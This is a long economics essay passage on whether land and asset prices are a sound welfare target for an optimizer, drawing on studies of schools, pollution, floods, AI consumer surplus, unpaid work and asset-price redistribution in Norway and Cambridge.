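| 2,500 | $400 | $100 | $500 | $125,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $200 | $300 | $1,000,000 |
| 40,000 | $25 | $400 | $425 | $8,000,000 |

Rent is not a cost in this calculation because the city owns the land and shares the proceeds among its residents. The cost per resident is lowest at a population of 10,000, where total land rent equals the $1,000,000 that the city spends on the public good.

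The theorem has three conditions. First, the economy must be large enough for nearly everyone to live in cities of the best size. A country with one and a half times the population of one ideal city is too small. Second, people must be spread efficiently among cities, which free movement doesn't guarantee. If two cities' worth of people live in one place, nobody may want to be the first to move to an empty site. Third, land must earn the same rent all around the city's edge, because otherwise there is no single baseline for measuring the extra rent. Fu (2025) tentatively extends the theorem to cities that change over time, using present values, and finds that it still holds with congestion if the city charges drivers correctly for the delays they cause.

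This doesn't justify maximizing land rent. At a population of 40,000, land rent is eight times as high as at the best size, but each resident is $125 a year worse off. Arnott and Stiglitz prove more generally that, under the theorem's conditions, land rent above public spending is a sign that a city has too many people. The equality also holds whether or not the public good is the right size, so a council can't use it to decide how large a park to build.

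### What must hold, and what an optimizer could change

The case for the target therefore rests on Brueckner's theorem. For a rise in land value to be a reliable sign of a gain in total welfare, roughly the following must be true:

- **Residents can leave, and the optimizer can't affect their alternatives.** An optimizer that governs a whole region breaks this condition, and profits by making the alternatives worse.
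- **Marginal buyers value a change about as much as the average resident does.** A thorough search would turn up the projects for which this is least true, because a project that marginal buyers overvalue scores better than it deserves.
- **Other towns don't make the same change.** An optimizer breaks this condition whenever it adopts one policy everywhere.
- **The supply of houses and towns stays fixed.** Builders usually break this one. An optimizer with power over zoning could enforce it by banning construction.
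- **The town's decisions have no effects outside it.** An optimizer that values only the town's land will ignore any such effects, as the council with the fenced park did.
- **Buyers know what they are getting.** An optimizer that controls what the town publishes could mislead them.

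## What do house prices register, and what do they overlook?

Brueckner's theorem assumes that buyers know what a town offers and bid accordingly. This is hard to check because towns differ in many ways at once. Suppose houses in a town with good schools cost $50,000 more than similar houses in a town with bad ones. The first town may also have quieter streets, richer residents and a faster train to the city, and the two prices alone don't show how much of the $50,000 is for the schools. Most of the progress since the 1960s has come from finding places that are alike in nearly every other respect.

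### Taxes and school spending

In *The Effects of Property Taxes and Local Public Spending on Property Values*, Oates (1969) studied house prices in 53 towns in the New Jersey suburbs of New York. He used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much prices vary with one feature when the others in the data stay the same. His data covered tax rates, school spending, distance from Manhattan, the size and age of the houses, and family incomes.

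Raising the property tax from 2% to 3% of a house's value, with no change in services, lowered the price of a typical $20,000 house by about $1,500. Oates calculated that the price would have fallen by about $2,260 if buyers had taken the whole increase into account, so prices reflected roughly two-thirds of it. That figure is less than the present value of an extra $200 a year because the tax bill shrinks as the house loses value. Spending another $100 a year on each pupil raised the price by about $1,200. A town that raised taxes and spent the money on its schools could therefore expect house prices to stay about the same, as Brueckner's theorem predicts for a town already near the efficient level of spending.

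Oates warned that these figures were only orders of magnitude. A regression can allow for family incomes if the researcher has data on them, but not for a pretty main street that nobody measured. Tax rates and house prices also affect each other, since a town with expensive houses can raise the same revenue from a lower rate. Oates adjusted for this, but comparing towns at a single moment can't fully rule it out.

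### Two sides of a school boundary

Sandra Black found a cleaner comparison in the suburbs of Boston. Where a street divides the areas served by two elementary schools, the houses on both sides share a neighborhood, a town government and a tax rate, but the children go to different schools. If houses on one side cost more, the school is the likely reason.

Black (1998), in *Measuring the Value of Better Schools*, explains how she came close to this ideal by comparing houses within 0.15 miles of a boundary. In simplified form, her equation is:

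log(price) = features of the house + boundary effect + γ × test score of the school

The boundary effect is a separate number for each boundary, and it accounts for whatever the houses on both sides have in common. γ is then the percentage by which prices rise with the school's test scores. Black found that scores 5% higher, a difference of about one standard deviation (a measure of spread) between schools, raised prices by 2.1%, or $4,000 on the average house. The usual regression gave an estimate about twice as large, so about half of that estimate reflected the value of the neighborhood rather than the school.

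School quality had a larger effect on price for houses with three or more bedrooms, where children are more likely to live, than for houses with one or two. This is good evidence that buyers were paying for the schools.

It is less clear which qualities of the schools parents were paying for. Schools on both sides of an attendance boundary belong to the same district and have similar budgets, so the differences in their scores come mostly from teachers, parents and the mix of pupils. If parents are paying for their children's classmates, a council can't give every school the same advantage, however much it spends.

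### Cleaner air

Air drifts across streets, so comparing houses on either side of a boundary, as studies of schools do, reveals little about the effect of pollution. Chay and Greenstone (2005), in *Does air quality matter?*, relied on a sudden change in the law instead. Under the US Clean Air Act, the federal government set a ceiling on particulates, the soot and dust in the air, and imposed strict rules on polluters in counties above it. Counties slightly over the ceiling were probably much like counties slightly under it, but only those over it had to clean up. Air quality therefore improved in some counties for a reason that had little to do with the local economy, and any extra rise in house prices there was probably due to cleaner air.

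House prices rose by 2% to 3.5% for each 10% fall in particulates. The regulations of the mid-1970s added about $45 billion to house values in the affected counties over the decade. Simpler comparisons gave much less stable results and sometimes implied that dirty air makes houses more expensive, presumably because busy factories bring wages as well as pollution.

Buyers clearly pay for clean air, but they seem to pay too little. Sullivan (2016), in *The True Cost of Air Pollution*, calls this a puzzle. The values economists infer from house prices are a fraction of the cost of the deaths particulates cause, and better research designs haven't closed the gap. Older estimates of the value of a one-unit reduction in particulates range from $233 to $260, while Chay and Greenstone's is $191. Yet house prices respond readily to school funding, crime and even the risk of childhood cancer.

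A low benefit from cleaner air is the least likely explanation, given how many people particulates kill. It is more plausible that buyers don't know about the harm, since harmful air can look clean. The method probably contributes too, because a county's average is a poor measure of what people breathe on a particular street. Prices also understate the benefit where builders respond to cleaner air by adding houses, or where the cost of moving keeps people from bidding.

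### Close votes on school buildings

The most useful evidence for judging a valuation target comes from American school bonds, because it measures a project's effects on both house prices and children. School districts usually borrow to pay for buildings and repay the debt from local property taxes. In almost every state, local voters must approve the borrowing, by majorities of between half and two-thirds. In June 2022, for example, the Fremont Union High School District in California asked voters to approve $275 million. It needed 55% of the vote and got 55.7%. A district that fell just short would probably have had similar schools and residents, so any later difference between the two is good evidence of what the money did.

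Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2024), in *What Works and for Whom?*, applied this idea to about 14,000 bond elections in 29 states. Districts that lose a vote often try again, on average after about three years, so the researchers compared each winner with districts that lost a vote in the same year and passed no bond for the next ten. They kept elections with wide margins but adjusted for the size of the margin, so that the estimates depend on what changes at the threshold. They also dropped Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma, where narrow defeats were suspiciously rare.

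Winning a vote raised spending on buildings by about $1,500 per student over five years. Eight years after the vote, test scores were about 0.08 standard deviations higher and house prices about 9% higher. But the averages conceal large differences between types of project:

| Type of project | Effect on test scores (standard deviations) | Effect on house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | +0.20 | None detected |
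| Safety and health, such as removing asbestos | +0.15 | None detected |
| Plumbing, roofs and furnaces | +0.15 | None detected |
| Computers and laboratories | +0.15 | +11% |
| Classroom space | +0.10 | +14% |
| Athletic facilities | None detected | +17% |

Across all the types of project in the study, the correlation between the effect on scores and the effect on prices was −0.07. A board that knew only how much a project would raise house prices could hardly have predicted whether it would help students learn.

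The average successful bond paid for about three types of project, so the figure for ventilation describes packages that included ventilation. The standard deviations measure variation between districts. Measured against variation between individual students, the gain from ventilation would be closer to 0.07. "None detected" does not rule out a modest effect. For athletic facilities, the estimate for test scores was +0.08, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

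The price effects are also suspiciously large. The study measures them against each district's 1989 prices, so they are a smaller share of current prices wherever prices have risen since. Even so, 17% of a house worth $100,000 in 1989 is $17,000, which seems far too much to pay for the use of a sports field when the typical bond raises spending by about $1,500 per student. The ranking of the projects is probably more reliable than the amounts.

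In the journal version, Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025) again find that ventilation helps students and that athletic facilities have no measurable academic benefit. They also conclude that spending on school buildings is efficient on average. That seems to conflict with a 9% rise in prices, which by Brueckner's reasoning suggests that districts had been spending too little. The working paper's explanation is that state governments often pay part of the bill, and residents welcome a building that other people help to pay for. When the researchers counted only local money, another $1,000 per student raised prices by just 0.8%, which suggests that the total was about right, though a district can still spend the right total on the wrong projects.

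### What a price-maximizing school board would build

Suppose a school board is told to maximize house prices and can afford one project. It would choose athletic facilities, because the study's estimates imply that these would add $17,000 to the price of a house worth $100,000 in 1989. Classrooms would add $14,000, computers and laboratories $11,000, and ventilation no detectable amount.

With unlimited credit, a school board judged on house prices might build all of these and be indifferent to ventilation. But forty states limit how much a district can borrow, so borrowing for a stadium can easily leave too little for a ventilation system. The board's choice would also depend on when prices are measured. The effect of athletic facilities on prices peaks three to five years after the vote and then declines, while the effect of classrooms lasts. A board judged on prices after four years therefore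 has more reason to build a stadium than one judged after ten, though neither has much reason to improve ventilation.

The conflict is sharpest in poorer districts. In the third of districts with the most children eligible for free or reduced-price school meals, ventilation raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and athletic facilities raised house prices by 30%. Biasi and colleagues estimate that raising these districts' building budgets to the level of richer ones would close about 8% of the test-score gap between them, and that spending the extra money on the projects that help learning most could close up to 25%. A board that chose projects by their effect on house prices would give up much of that difference.

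School boards don't maximize house prices today, and poorer districts are slightly more likely than richer ones to pay for ventilation and safety. An optimizer would pursue house prices more consistently and would drop any ventilation work that buyers wouldn't pay extra for.

### Would better-informed buyers choose differently?

A defender of house prices as a target could reply that test scores are also only a proxy, and that buyers may be right to care about other things. A stadium gives teenagers somewhere to play and a town somewhere to meet. People without children may enjoy it every week, while a new boiler does nothing for them. *The Value of School Facilities*, by Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein, studied close bond votes in California and suggested that parents value things that test scores don't measure, such as safety. The later version, *The Value of School Facility Investments*,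 found that buyers would pay $1.50 or more for each $1 of spending, and that better scores explained only a small part of this.

This reply is convincing about the stadium but less so about ventilation, which raises test scores that parents demonstrably pay for. But even well-informed parents might not pay much. In the suburbs Black studied, an increase of one standard deviation in a school's scores added 2.1% to the price of a house. If the same rate applied in the bond study's districts, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would add about 0.4%, or $800 on the average house in Black's sample. The bond study could easily miss an effect that small.

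Taxes make the zero effect on prices even harder to interpret. A buyer in a district that has passed a bond also takes on a share of the debt, so an unchanged price could mean that buyers value the new ventilation at about what it costs them. In that case, buyers know about the ventilation and care about it, and the board has simply found another project that raises prices more.

Still, there is some evidence that people are unaware of school repairs. Biasi suggests in FutureEd's *Q&A* that people may not know when a school removes asbestos or replaces its roof. Ballots describe what a bond will pay for, but perhaps only a fifth of eligible voters turn out for local elections, and many later home buyers come from elsewhere.

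The timing of price rises also suggests that buyers respond to what they can see. In the national study, prices climbed over about eight years after a successful vote. If buyers had been following the plans closely, prices would have jumped at the news, as they did for the promised park. *May 2023 Research Roundup School Facility Investments* (2023) reports similar evidence from Los Angeles, where house prices rose by 6% when a new school was built, with little sign of a rise beforehand. Students there also learned more, and buyers valued the buildings at about 1.6 times their cost, so a visible project can improve learning and raise prices. This explanation fits California as a whole less well, since Cellini and colleagues found that prices there rose immediately after a successful vote.

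Better information would therefore help, but it might not change what the board builds. If buyers knew exactly what ventilation does and still preferred a stadium, building one would satisfy buyers but serve students less well. Black notes that house prices measure what better schools are worth to parents, not to the children who attend them. Prices also leave out what the rest of society gains from educated people.

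### Hazards that buyers cannot see

Many toxic pollutants are easy to overlook because they have no color or smell and few monitors measure them. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, tested whether house prices reflect such pollutants, using more than 1,600 openings and closings of industrial plants in Texas, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Florida. They compared homes and births within a mile of each plant with those one to two miles away. Both groups could benefit from the plant's jobs, but air monitors showed higher levels of toxic pollution only within a mile.

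When a plant opened, house prices within half a mile fell by about 11%, for a total loss of about $4.25 million. Buyers were evidently aware of the plant, but the harm to health extended farther than the large fall in prices. Babies born within a mile of an operating plant were about 3% more likely to have a low birthweight, and the effect was about as large between half a mile and a mile away as it was within half a mile. An earlier draft, *Do Housing Prices Reflect Environmental Health Risks?*, cites this mismatch as a reason to doubt the usual assumption that buyers have perfect information.

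The mismatch matters because the outer ring is large. A circle with a one-mile radius has four times the area of one with a half-mile radius, so if homes are evenly spread, three-quarters of the households exposed to the pollution live where house prices barely reflect it.

Buyers' ignorance of the health risk is probably a large part of the reason. The fall in prices within half a mile may have more to do with the sight of chimneys and the noise of trucks than with air pollution. But the measured risk to each household is also small. About 7% or 8% of American babies have a low birthweight, so a 3% increase in that rate means roughly two more cases in every thousand births. Even a fully informed buyer might want only a small discount for that risk alone, which would be hard to detect. The plants may also cause cancers and other illnesses that don't appear in birth records, in which case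 an informed buyer would want a larger discount.

Plant closings are more troubling for a valuation target. Currie and colleagues found that house prices hardly recovered when a plant closed, even though its emissions stopped. They suggest that the abandoned plant is still ugly, that buyers fear contaminated soil, or that people expect the plant to reopen. These concerns are reasonable, so the weak response doesn't prove that buyers are ignorant. The estimate also depends on the method. An earlier draft of the paper found that prices within a mile fell by only 1.5% when a plant opened and rose by the same amount when it closed.

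If the published figures are right, a council that maximized land values would raise them little by closing a toxic plant. Putting trees in front of the plant might raise them more. The council would have good reason to keep a new plant half a mile from expensive houses, but much less reason to keep it a mile away.

### Rivers and floods

The effect of river clean-ups on house prices is similarly hard to interpret. Since 1972, the US government has given cities large grants under the Clean Water Act to build better sewage treatment plants. The economists David Keiser and Joseph Shapiro reported in 2019 that these grants made rivers measurably cleaner, but the value of nearby homes rose by only about a quarter of what the grants cost. A land-value optimizer that relied on that figure alone would cancel most of the projects.

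The price effect doesn't establish that the projects were wasteful. Homeowners may not notice a change in the water's bacteria or oxygen. The method also leaves out visitors who come from farther away to fish or swim, and people who like knowing that the river is clean. But the benefit to residents may be modest, because cities treat their drinking water anyway. The price effect can't distinguish between these explanations, so it gives at best a lower bound on the total benefit.

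Economists can test more directly whether buyers are making a mistake about floods, because they can estimate the expected damage without using house prices. Suppose floods do an average of $1,000 of damage a year to a house by a river. At a discount rate of 5%, it should sell for $20,000 less than an identical house on higher ground. If the actual difference is $5,000, the house by the river is overvalued by $15,000.

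In 2023, Jesse Gourevitch and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the whole United States and estimated that homes exposed to flooding were overvalued by $121 billion to $237 billion in total, depending on the discount rate. The most overvalued homes were concentrated in coastal counties where sellers had no legal duty to disclose flood risk and residents worried less about climate change. This pattern suggests ignorance, or at least optimism, more clearly than any of the evidence on schools or rivers does. A low benefit from avoiding floods can't explain the overvaluation, because the calculation starts from the cost of the damage.

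The estimate still depends on the flood model and on who pays for repairs. If a buyer expects cheap public insurance or disaster aid to cover $750 of the $1,000 annual loss, a $5,000 discount is right for the buyer, and taxpayers bear the rest of the loss. Telling buyers about the risk would correct the price only for the part of the loss they bear themselves. Where buyers are unaware of the risk, a council seeking the highest land value would have a reason to withhold the flood maps.

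## Which goods never enter an asset price?

Some benefits would stay out of asset prices even if every buyer were fully informed, because nobody owns a sellable claim to them.

### What customers would have paid

A share price depends on what customers pay, so it leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have paid and what they do pay. This matters because surplus doesn't always rise and fall with revenue. Suppose a software company can build one of two apps at the same cost, and must charge every customer the same price. The first is worth $10 a month to each of a million people. The company charges $10, earns $10 million a month and leaves its customers no better off. The second is worth $20 a month to 400,000 people and $9 to another 600,000. The company earns the most by charging $9, which brings in $9 million a month, although the app is worth $13.4 million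 to its users. A company that maximizes its share price builds the first app, even though it is worth $3.4 million a month less to users than the second.

The gap between price and usefulness is widest for free services. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that advanced AI could widen this gap, because an abundant digital good may cost almost nothing but be immensely useful. AI chatbots already fit that description for most of their users.

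Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the surplus from these tools by asking American users what it would take to make them stop. In March 2026, about 1,900 people answered whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw a single sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500. Fewer people refuse as the sum rises, so the answers trace out a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user:

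average value = ∫ (share of users who would refuse $p) dp, from p = 0 to p = 500

The average was $124.50 a month. Somebody who gives up a service also stops paying for it, so this figure is net of any subscription. With 115 million users, it comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July 2026. That last increase came from new users, because the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

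The companies collected little of this surplus. Worldwide consumer revenue from the tools was about $14.2 billion in 2025, roughly an eighth of the estimated surplus in the United States alone. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, found from card records that only about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, and that those who paid switched providers readily. Investors may expect free users to start paying, but Egan and colleagues expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the surplus unless model quality diverges substantially.

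The surplus is much less certain than a sales figure. The median user would have given up the tools for about $11 a month, so the average depends on a minority who value them very highly. About 12% of respondents refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. Some of them might have wanted far more, in which case the estimate is too low. But the question was hypothetical, and a respondent who clicks "no" without thinking looks the same as one whose job depends on the tool.

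The sample may also include too many enthusiasts. A quarter of the users in the survey had access to a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of all adults, compared with 2.9% in the card records. Employer-paid subscriptions probably explain some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it. Even a quarter of the estimated surplus for 2025 would be twice what consumers worldwide paid.

### What inventors keep

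Customers also gain when competitors copy an invention and its price falls. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated how much of the benefit inventors keep. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 to make and sells for $1,000, until a firm finds a way to make it for $900. In Nordhaus's model, the firm keeps a fraction of the saving, and that fraction shrinks as patents expire and rivals catch up. His central figures are 7% in the first year, falling by 20% a year after that. The firm would sell the machine for $907 at first and for less than $901 ten years later, and its customers would get the rest of the saving.

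Nordhaus arrived at the 7% by comparing profits with productivity in the American economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits rose only a little when productivity grew quickly, whereas they would have risen sharply if inventors had kept most of the value they created. He concludes that inventors keep about 2.2% of the total present value their inventions create for society, or 1.3% to 3.3% under other assumptions.

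The 2.2% is a rough average over everything that raised productivity, including things like better weather forecasts that no firm could own. Nordhaus took the 20% decline from data on patent renewals because estimating it from profits gave impossible values, apparently because profits and productivity both follow the business cycle. The 2.2% also excludes the normal return that investors could have earned elsewhere, so the firm's shares are worth more than it suggests, but that return only repays investors for their money and their risk.

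For an optimizer, the differences between inventions matter more than the average. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of their products while their patents last, but farmers have kept very little of the gains from better farming. Suppose a firm can afford one of two research projects. The first would bring society $1 billion, of which the firm would keep 2.2%, or $22 million. The second would bring society $50 million, of which the firm would keep half, or $25 million. The second project would raise the share price more, even though its benefit to society is only a twentieth as large.

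Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the technology boom of the late 1990s, when the value of "new economy" companies rose by about $5.8 trillion. That rise could have made sense if the companies were going to keep at least half of the gains from faster innovation. If they kept 7%, the same innovation, with the same benefit to society, justified an increase of about $410 billion.

### Faster vaccines

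In early 2021, vaccine makers were offered only a small fraction of what faster production was worth. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated the value of adding capacity for a billion courses a year to an assumed three billion. They put the worldwide harm from the pandemic at $1 trillion a month. The extra capacity would have brought widespread vaccination forward by more than four months, though much of the harm would have ended before then, once the most vulnerable people were vaccinated. They valued the extra capacity at $576 billion if it opened in July and $989 billion if it opened in April, or $576 to $989 per course of yearly capacity. Governments were paying $6 to $40 per course.

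The contracts gave companies little reason to hurry. A company with an order for 100 million courses at $20 each earns $2 billion whether it delivers them in three months or in twelve, and the slower factory is cheaper to build. Castillo and colleagues therefore urged governments to pay for capacity as well as doses. A vaccine maker's share price would then reflect some of the benefit of speed, so how much of that benefit the price leaves out depends partly on how buyers write their contracts.

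The $1 trillion is a rough assumption, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output. But even a tenth of the estimated benefit would exceed the highest price per course.

A broader valuation target would have done better here. Half of the estimated benefit is output that the pandemic would otherwise have destroyed, and some of that would have shown up in the share prices of airlines, hotels and shops. An optimizer that maximized the value of all assets might well have built factories that a vaccine company would not. It would still have left out most of the other half, which comes from preventing losses of health and schooling.

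### Work that nobody pays for

A grandmother who looks after a child every afternoon does something valuable, but nobody can buy a share in it. According to GAO's *Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 study by the US Congress's audit agency, Americans did unpaid household work worth at least $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion in 2024, about a fifth of GDP. Caring for children and adults made up $1.1 trillion to $1.4 trillion, not counting the hours when a parent watches a child while doing something else.

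Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, explains how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis makes its own estimates. The bureau treats each household as a firm that sells services to itself, and assumes that the firm makes no profit:

value added = wage × hours worked + cost of using durable goods such as cars and stoves

Bridgman also adds the cost of the ingredients, so that a home-cooked meal can be compared with a restaurant meal. By this measure, services that households produce for themselves made up 30% of all American consumption, paid and unpaid, in 2024.

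The *Household Satellite Account, UK*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), gives a much higher figure of £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP. That share is two and a half times the American one, and differences in measurement probably explain at least part of the gap. The largest item in the British account, at £458 billion, is transport, which includes people driving themselves around, and the ONS uses taxi prices to help value it. The previous edition put household services at 61% of GDP in 2023, before statisticians changed their rules about which purchases count as inputs. The omission is clearly very large, but these estimates vary too much to establish its size.

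The ONS counts only services that a household could hire somebody else to provide without making them worth less to the family. This excludes friendship, because a paid companion is not a friend, and much of what a child gets from a parent. When the ONS does count a parent's time, it values it at what a childminder would charge.

A valuation target would leave out unpaid care until somebody sold it, even the part that statisticians can count. Suppose a father stops looking after his daughter and pays a nursery, which makes $1,000 a year in profit from her place. At a discount rate of 5%, the nursery's value rises by $20,000. His employer's value may rise too. Nothing lost at home counts against the target, so the change scores as an improvement whether the girl is happier or miserable at the nursery.

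### Places that people never visit

Many people want whales or a wild coast to survive even though they never expect to see them. Economists call this existence value. They can't infer it from what people buy, so they ask about it in surveys, a method called contingent valuation. Respondents typically learn about a plan to protect something and what it would cost each household, then say whether they would vote for it.

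The best-known example followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989. Economists led by Richard Carson, working for the state, asked Americans whether they would pay a one-time tax for escort ships to prevent another such spill. Few of those households would ever have seen the coast, but the median household was willing to pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the country.

Critics doubted that such answers measure anything. In research that Exxon funded, a team led by William Desvousges asked separate groups what they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If people were valuing the birds, they should have offered considerably more to save a hundred times as many. They may instead have been naming an amount that seemed decent to give to a good cause, in which case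 their answers for every good cause would soon add up to more than their incomes.

In 1993, a US government panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow took a middle position. It concluded that surveys could give a court a starting point for assessing damages if they met strict conditions, such as reminding respondents of their budgets and checking that they would pay more for larger benefits. Carson and other defenders of the method say that well-designed surveys usually pass this check. Failing it is a good reason to discard a survey, but passing it doesn't establish that the survey's dollar amounts are right.

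The wording of the question also matters, because people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, often several times as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about giving up chatbots because users already had them. No survey can settle whether to ask people what they would pay for a wild coast or what they would accept for its loss, because that depends on whether one thinks the coast is already theirs.

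Official statisticians have begun to count some of nature's benefits. The ONS's *Inclusive wealth and income accounts, UK* (2025), still in development, include ecosystem services and unpaid household work alongside GDP.

### When something nearby has a price

Economists can reply that many unpriced goods raise the price of something people buy, as a park does for the land beside it. Birdwatchers fill the hotels near a marsh, and parents pay extra to live where neighbors look after one another's children. A benefit raises a price in this way when people have to buy a particular thing to enjoy it and sellers can't easily supply more of that thing.

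Much of the surplus from chatbots never enters an asset price. People need a phone or a computer to use one, but manufacturers can make more of those, so competition limits how far their prices rise. A chatbot also works as well in Ohio as in California, so people have no reason to pay more for land in either state to use one.

Henry George made a more ambitious version of the reply, arguing that the gains from progress end up in land rents because people who save money on other things bid more for places to live. This is plausible for the cheaper machine, since a customer who saves $93 can spend it on rent. It is much less plausible for a free service, because a user who would have to be paid $124.50 to give up a chatbot for a month doesn't have an extra $124.50 to spend on rent.

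Friendship rarely shows up in house prices either. A woman might be willing to pay $20,000 extra for a house next to her oldest friend, but other bidders have their friends elsewhere, so she can usually buy it at the ordinary price. People can also value a species they will never see without buying anything.

The price of nearby land often includes only part of a good's benefit. Suppose a marsh adds $5,000 to the value of each of the 200 houses beside it, or $1 million in total, and draining it would create building land worth $3 million. A council that maximizes land value drains the marsh. Now suppose a survey finds that ten million households elsewhere would each pay $1 to keep it. If the council counts their $10 million, it should keep the marsh, even if the households overstated their value fourfold. If they overstated it tenfold, the council should drain the marsh, and the answers about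 birds suggest that errors of that size are possible. A council that looks only at land values in effect counts these households' value as zero.

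## Who gains and who loses when asset prices rise?

A house price can rise because a park opens nearby or because the discount rate falls. Both rises count equally under a valuation target, but the second only increases what buyers pay sellers.

### The seller, the buyer and the neighbor

Suppose living in a certain house is worth $15,000 a year. At a discount rate of 5%, the house costs $300,000. If the rate falls to 3.75%, it costs $400,000. A retiree who sells the house and moves in with her daughter receives an extra $100,000, which the couple who buy it have to pay. A neighbor who owns an identical house and never moves is $100,000 richer on paper but lives as before. A target that included the value of both houses would rise by $200,000, although these people have gained nothing in total.

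Fagereng, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Asset-Price Redistribution*, give a general formula for such cases:

welfare gain = Σ (net sales in year t × price deviation in year t) / Rᵗ

Net sales are the value of what a person sells in a year minus the value of what they buy. The price deviation is the share of the price that exists only because prices grew faster than the asset's income, and R is one plus the discount rate. The retiree has net sales of $400,000 and the deviation is 25%, so she gains $100,000. If she waited ten years to sell at the same price, her gain would be worth about $61,000 today at a discount rate of 5%. The couple lose $100,000 now. If they sell for $400,000 in twenty years, they recover about $38,000 in present value and are still about $62,000 worse off.

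The formula comes from a model that is easiest to follow with two periods. A person starts with N₋₁ shares and keeps N₀ of them after trading at price P. Each share pays a dividend D in the second period, and the person also earns Y₀ and then Y₁ from work. Consumption in the two periods is:

C₀ = Y₀ + (N₋₁ − N₀)P

C₁ = Y₁ + N₀D

The person chooses N₀ to maximize U(C₀) + βU(C₁), where U is the utility of consumption and β is the weight on the later period. Now let the price rise by a small amount dP while the dividend stays the same. If the person sticks to the same trades, C₀ rises by (N₋₁ − N₀)dP. The person may decide to trade differently, but N₀ was already the best choice, so a small change in it makes almost no difference to utility. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) Utility therefore rises by U′(C₀)(N₋₁ − N₀)dP, where U′(C₀) is the utility of one more dollar today. Dividing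 by U′(C₀) turns the result into dollars:

welfare gain = (N₋₁ − N₀)dP

The quantity in brackets is the number of shares the person sells. It is positive for the retiree, negative for the couple and zero for the neighbor. Every sale is someone else's purchase, so the gains and losses add up to zero when people trade only with one another. If the dividend rises too, everyone who still holds a share benefits, which is why the neighbor would gain from a park.

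This result partly settles an argument among economists. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman, among others, have treated rising asset values as a gain for the wealthy, while John Cochrane and Paul Krugman have called them paper gains that don't change incomes. Fagereng and colleagues find both views incomplete, because the retiree can spend her gain while the neighbor's exists only on paper.

Cheaper borrowing would cancel the couple's loss if they borrowed the whole price and never repaid it. They would pay $15,000 a year in interest at either price, because 5% of $300,000 equals 3.75% of $400,000. In practice, people pay off their mortgages, and mortgage rates may fall by less than the return on housing does.

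### Twenty-five years in Norway

Norway keeps unusually complete records of who buys and sells what. Fagereng and colleagues used them to apply the formula to every Norwegian adult from 1994 to 2019, covering houses, shares, debts and bank deposits. They included assets that people owned through chains of up to ten companies. They compared actual prices with a baseline in which the ratio of each type of asset's price to its income stayed at its average for 1992 to 1996. House prices in fact rose much faster than rents.

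Paper gains averaged 16.4% of people's total wealth, which includes future earnings, but welfare gains averaged 0.0%. Welfare effects ranged from a loss of 30% of total wealth at the 1st percentile to a gain of 27% at the 99th. In dollars, the same percentiles were a loss of $185,000 and a gain of $273,000. Large paper gains were a poor guide to who had benefited, since the rank correlation between paper gains and welfare gains was only 0.19.

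People aged 15 or younger at the end of 1993 lost about $13,000 each on average, while older adults gained around $22,000. Most of these losses and gains came from the young buying houses from the old. Lower mortgage rates offset only part of the young's losses, because mortgage rates fell by 2.5 percentage points while annual rent as a share of house prices fell by 5.7.

Fagereng and colleagues also describe a transfer from poor to wealthy. When they ranked people by wealth within each age group, the top 1% had gained $73,000 on average and people near the 10th percentile almost nothing. The gains were closer as a share of total wealth, at about 1.8% from the 20th percentile to the 80th and 3.1% for the top 1%. So the rise in prices favored the wealthy, but by much less than their paper gains of 44.5% would suggest.

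The formula is exact only for small price changes, and it ignores uncertainty about income, limits on borrowing and whatever happens after 2019. Allowing for all of these reduced the average loss of people aged 20 or under from $12,600 to $4,300. But it raised the gains of people aged 20 to 40, so the gap between the two groups widened from $38,000 to about $47,000. One of these adjustments counts a gain for owners who never sell, because a more valuable house lets them borrow at a lower interest rate. The effect was small in Norway, where people who had borrowed the full value of their house paid a rate only about 0.2 percentage points higher than people with hardly any debt.

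Norwegian households gained slightly on average, by about $10,000 each, but the government was on the other side of many of these trades. It saves through a large sovereign wealth fund, and higher asset prices and lower interest rates reduce what its savings earn. Households will eventually pay for this through higher taxes or smaller pensions, and much of that may well fall on the young, who have already lost from rising asset prices. The average also gives everyone's dollars equal weight. As Fagereng and colleagues gave more weight to poorer people, the overall gain shrank and eventually became a loss.

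### Tenants in Cambridge

A tenant has no house to sell, so a rise in house prices that leaves rents unchanged matters only to tenants who hope to buy. But many policies raise prices by raising rents. From 1970 to 1994, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, capped rents on most rental homes built before 1969, which made up about a third of its housing. The controlled homes typically rented for at least 40% less than similar homes nearby, though they tended to be in worse repair. In November 1994, Massachusetts voters abolished rent control by 51% to 49%, although nearly 60% of voters in the cities that had it voted to keep it. Most of the caps ended two months later.

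Autor, Palmer and Pathak (2014), in *Housing Market Spillovers*, used this sudden change to measure how rent control had affected property values. Controlled and uncontrolled homes stood side by side, and some neighborhoods had far more controlled homes than others. By comparing these homes and neighborhoods, they estimated that decontrol added $2.0 billion to the value of Cambridge's housing by 2004, about a quarter of the total rise over the decade.

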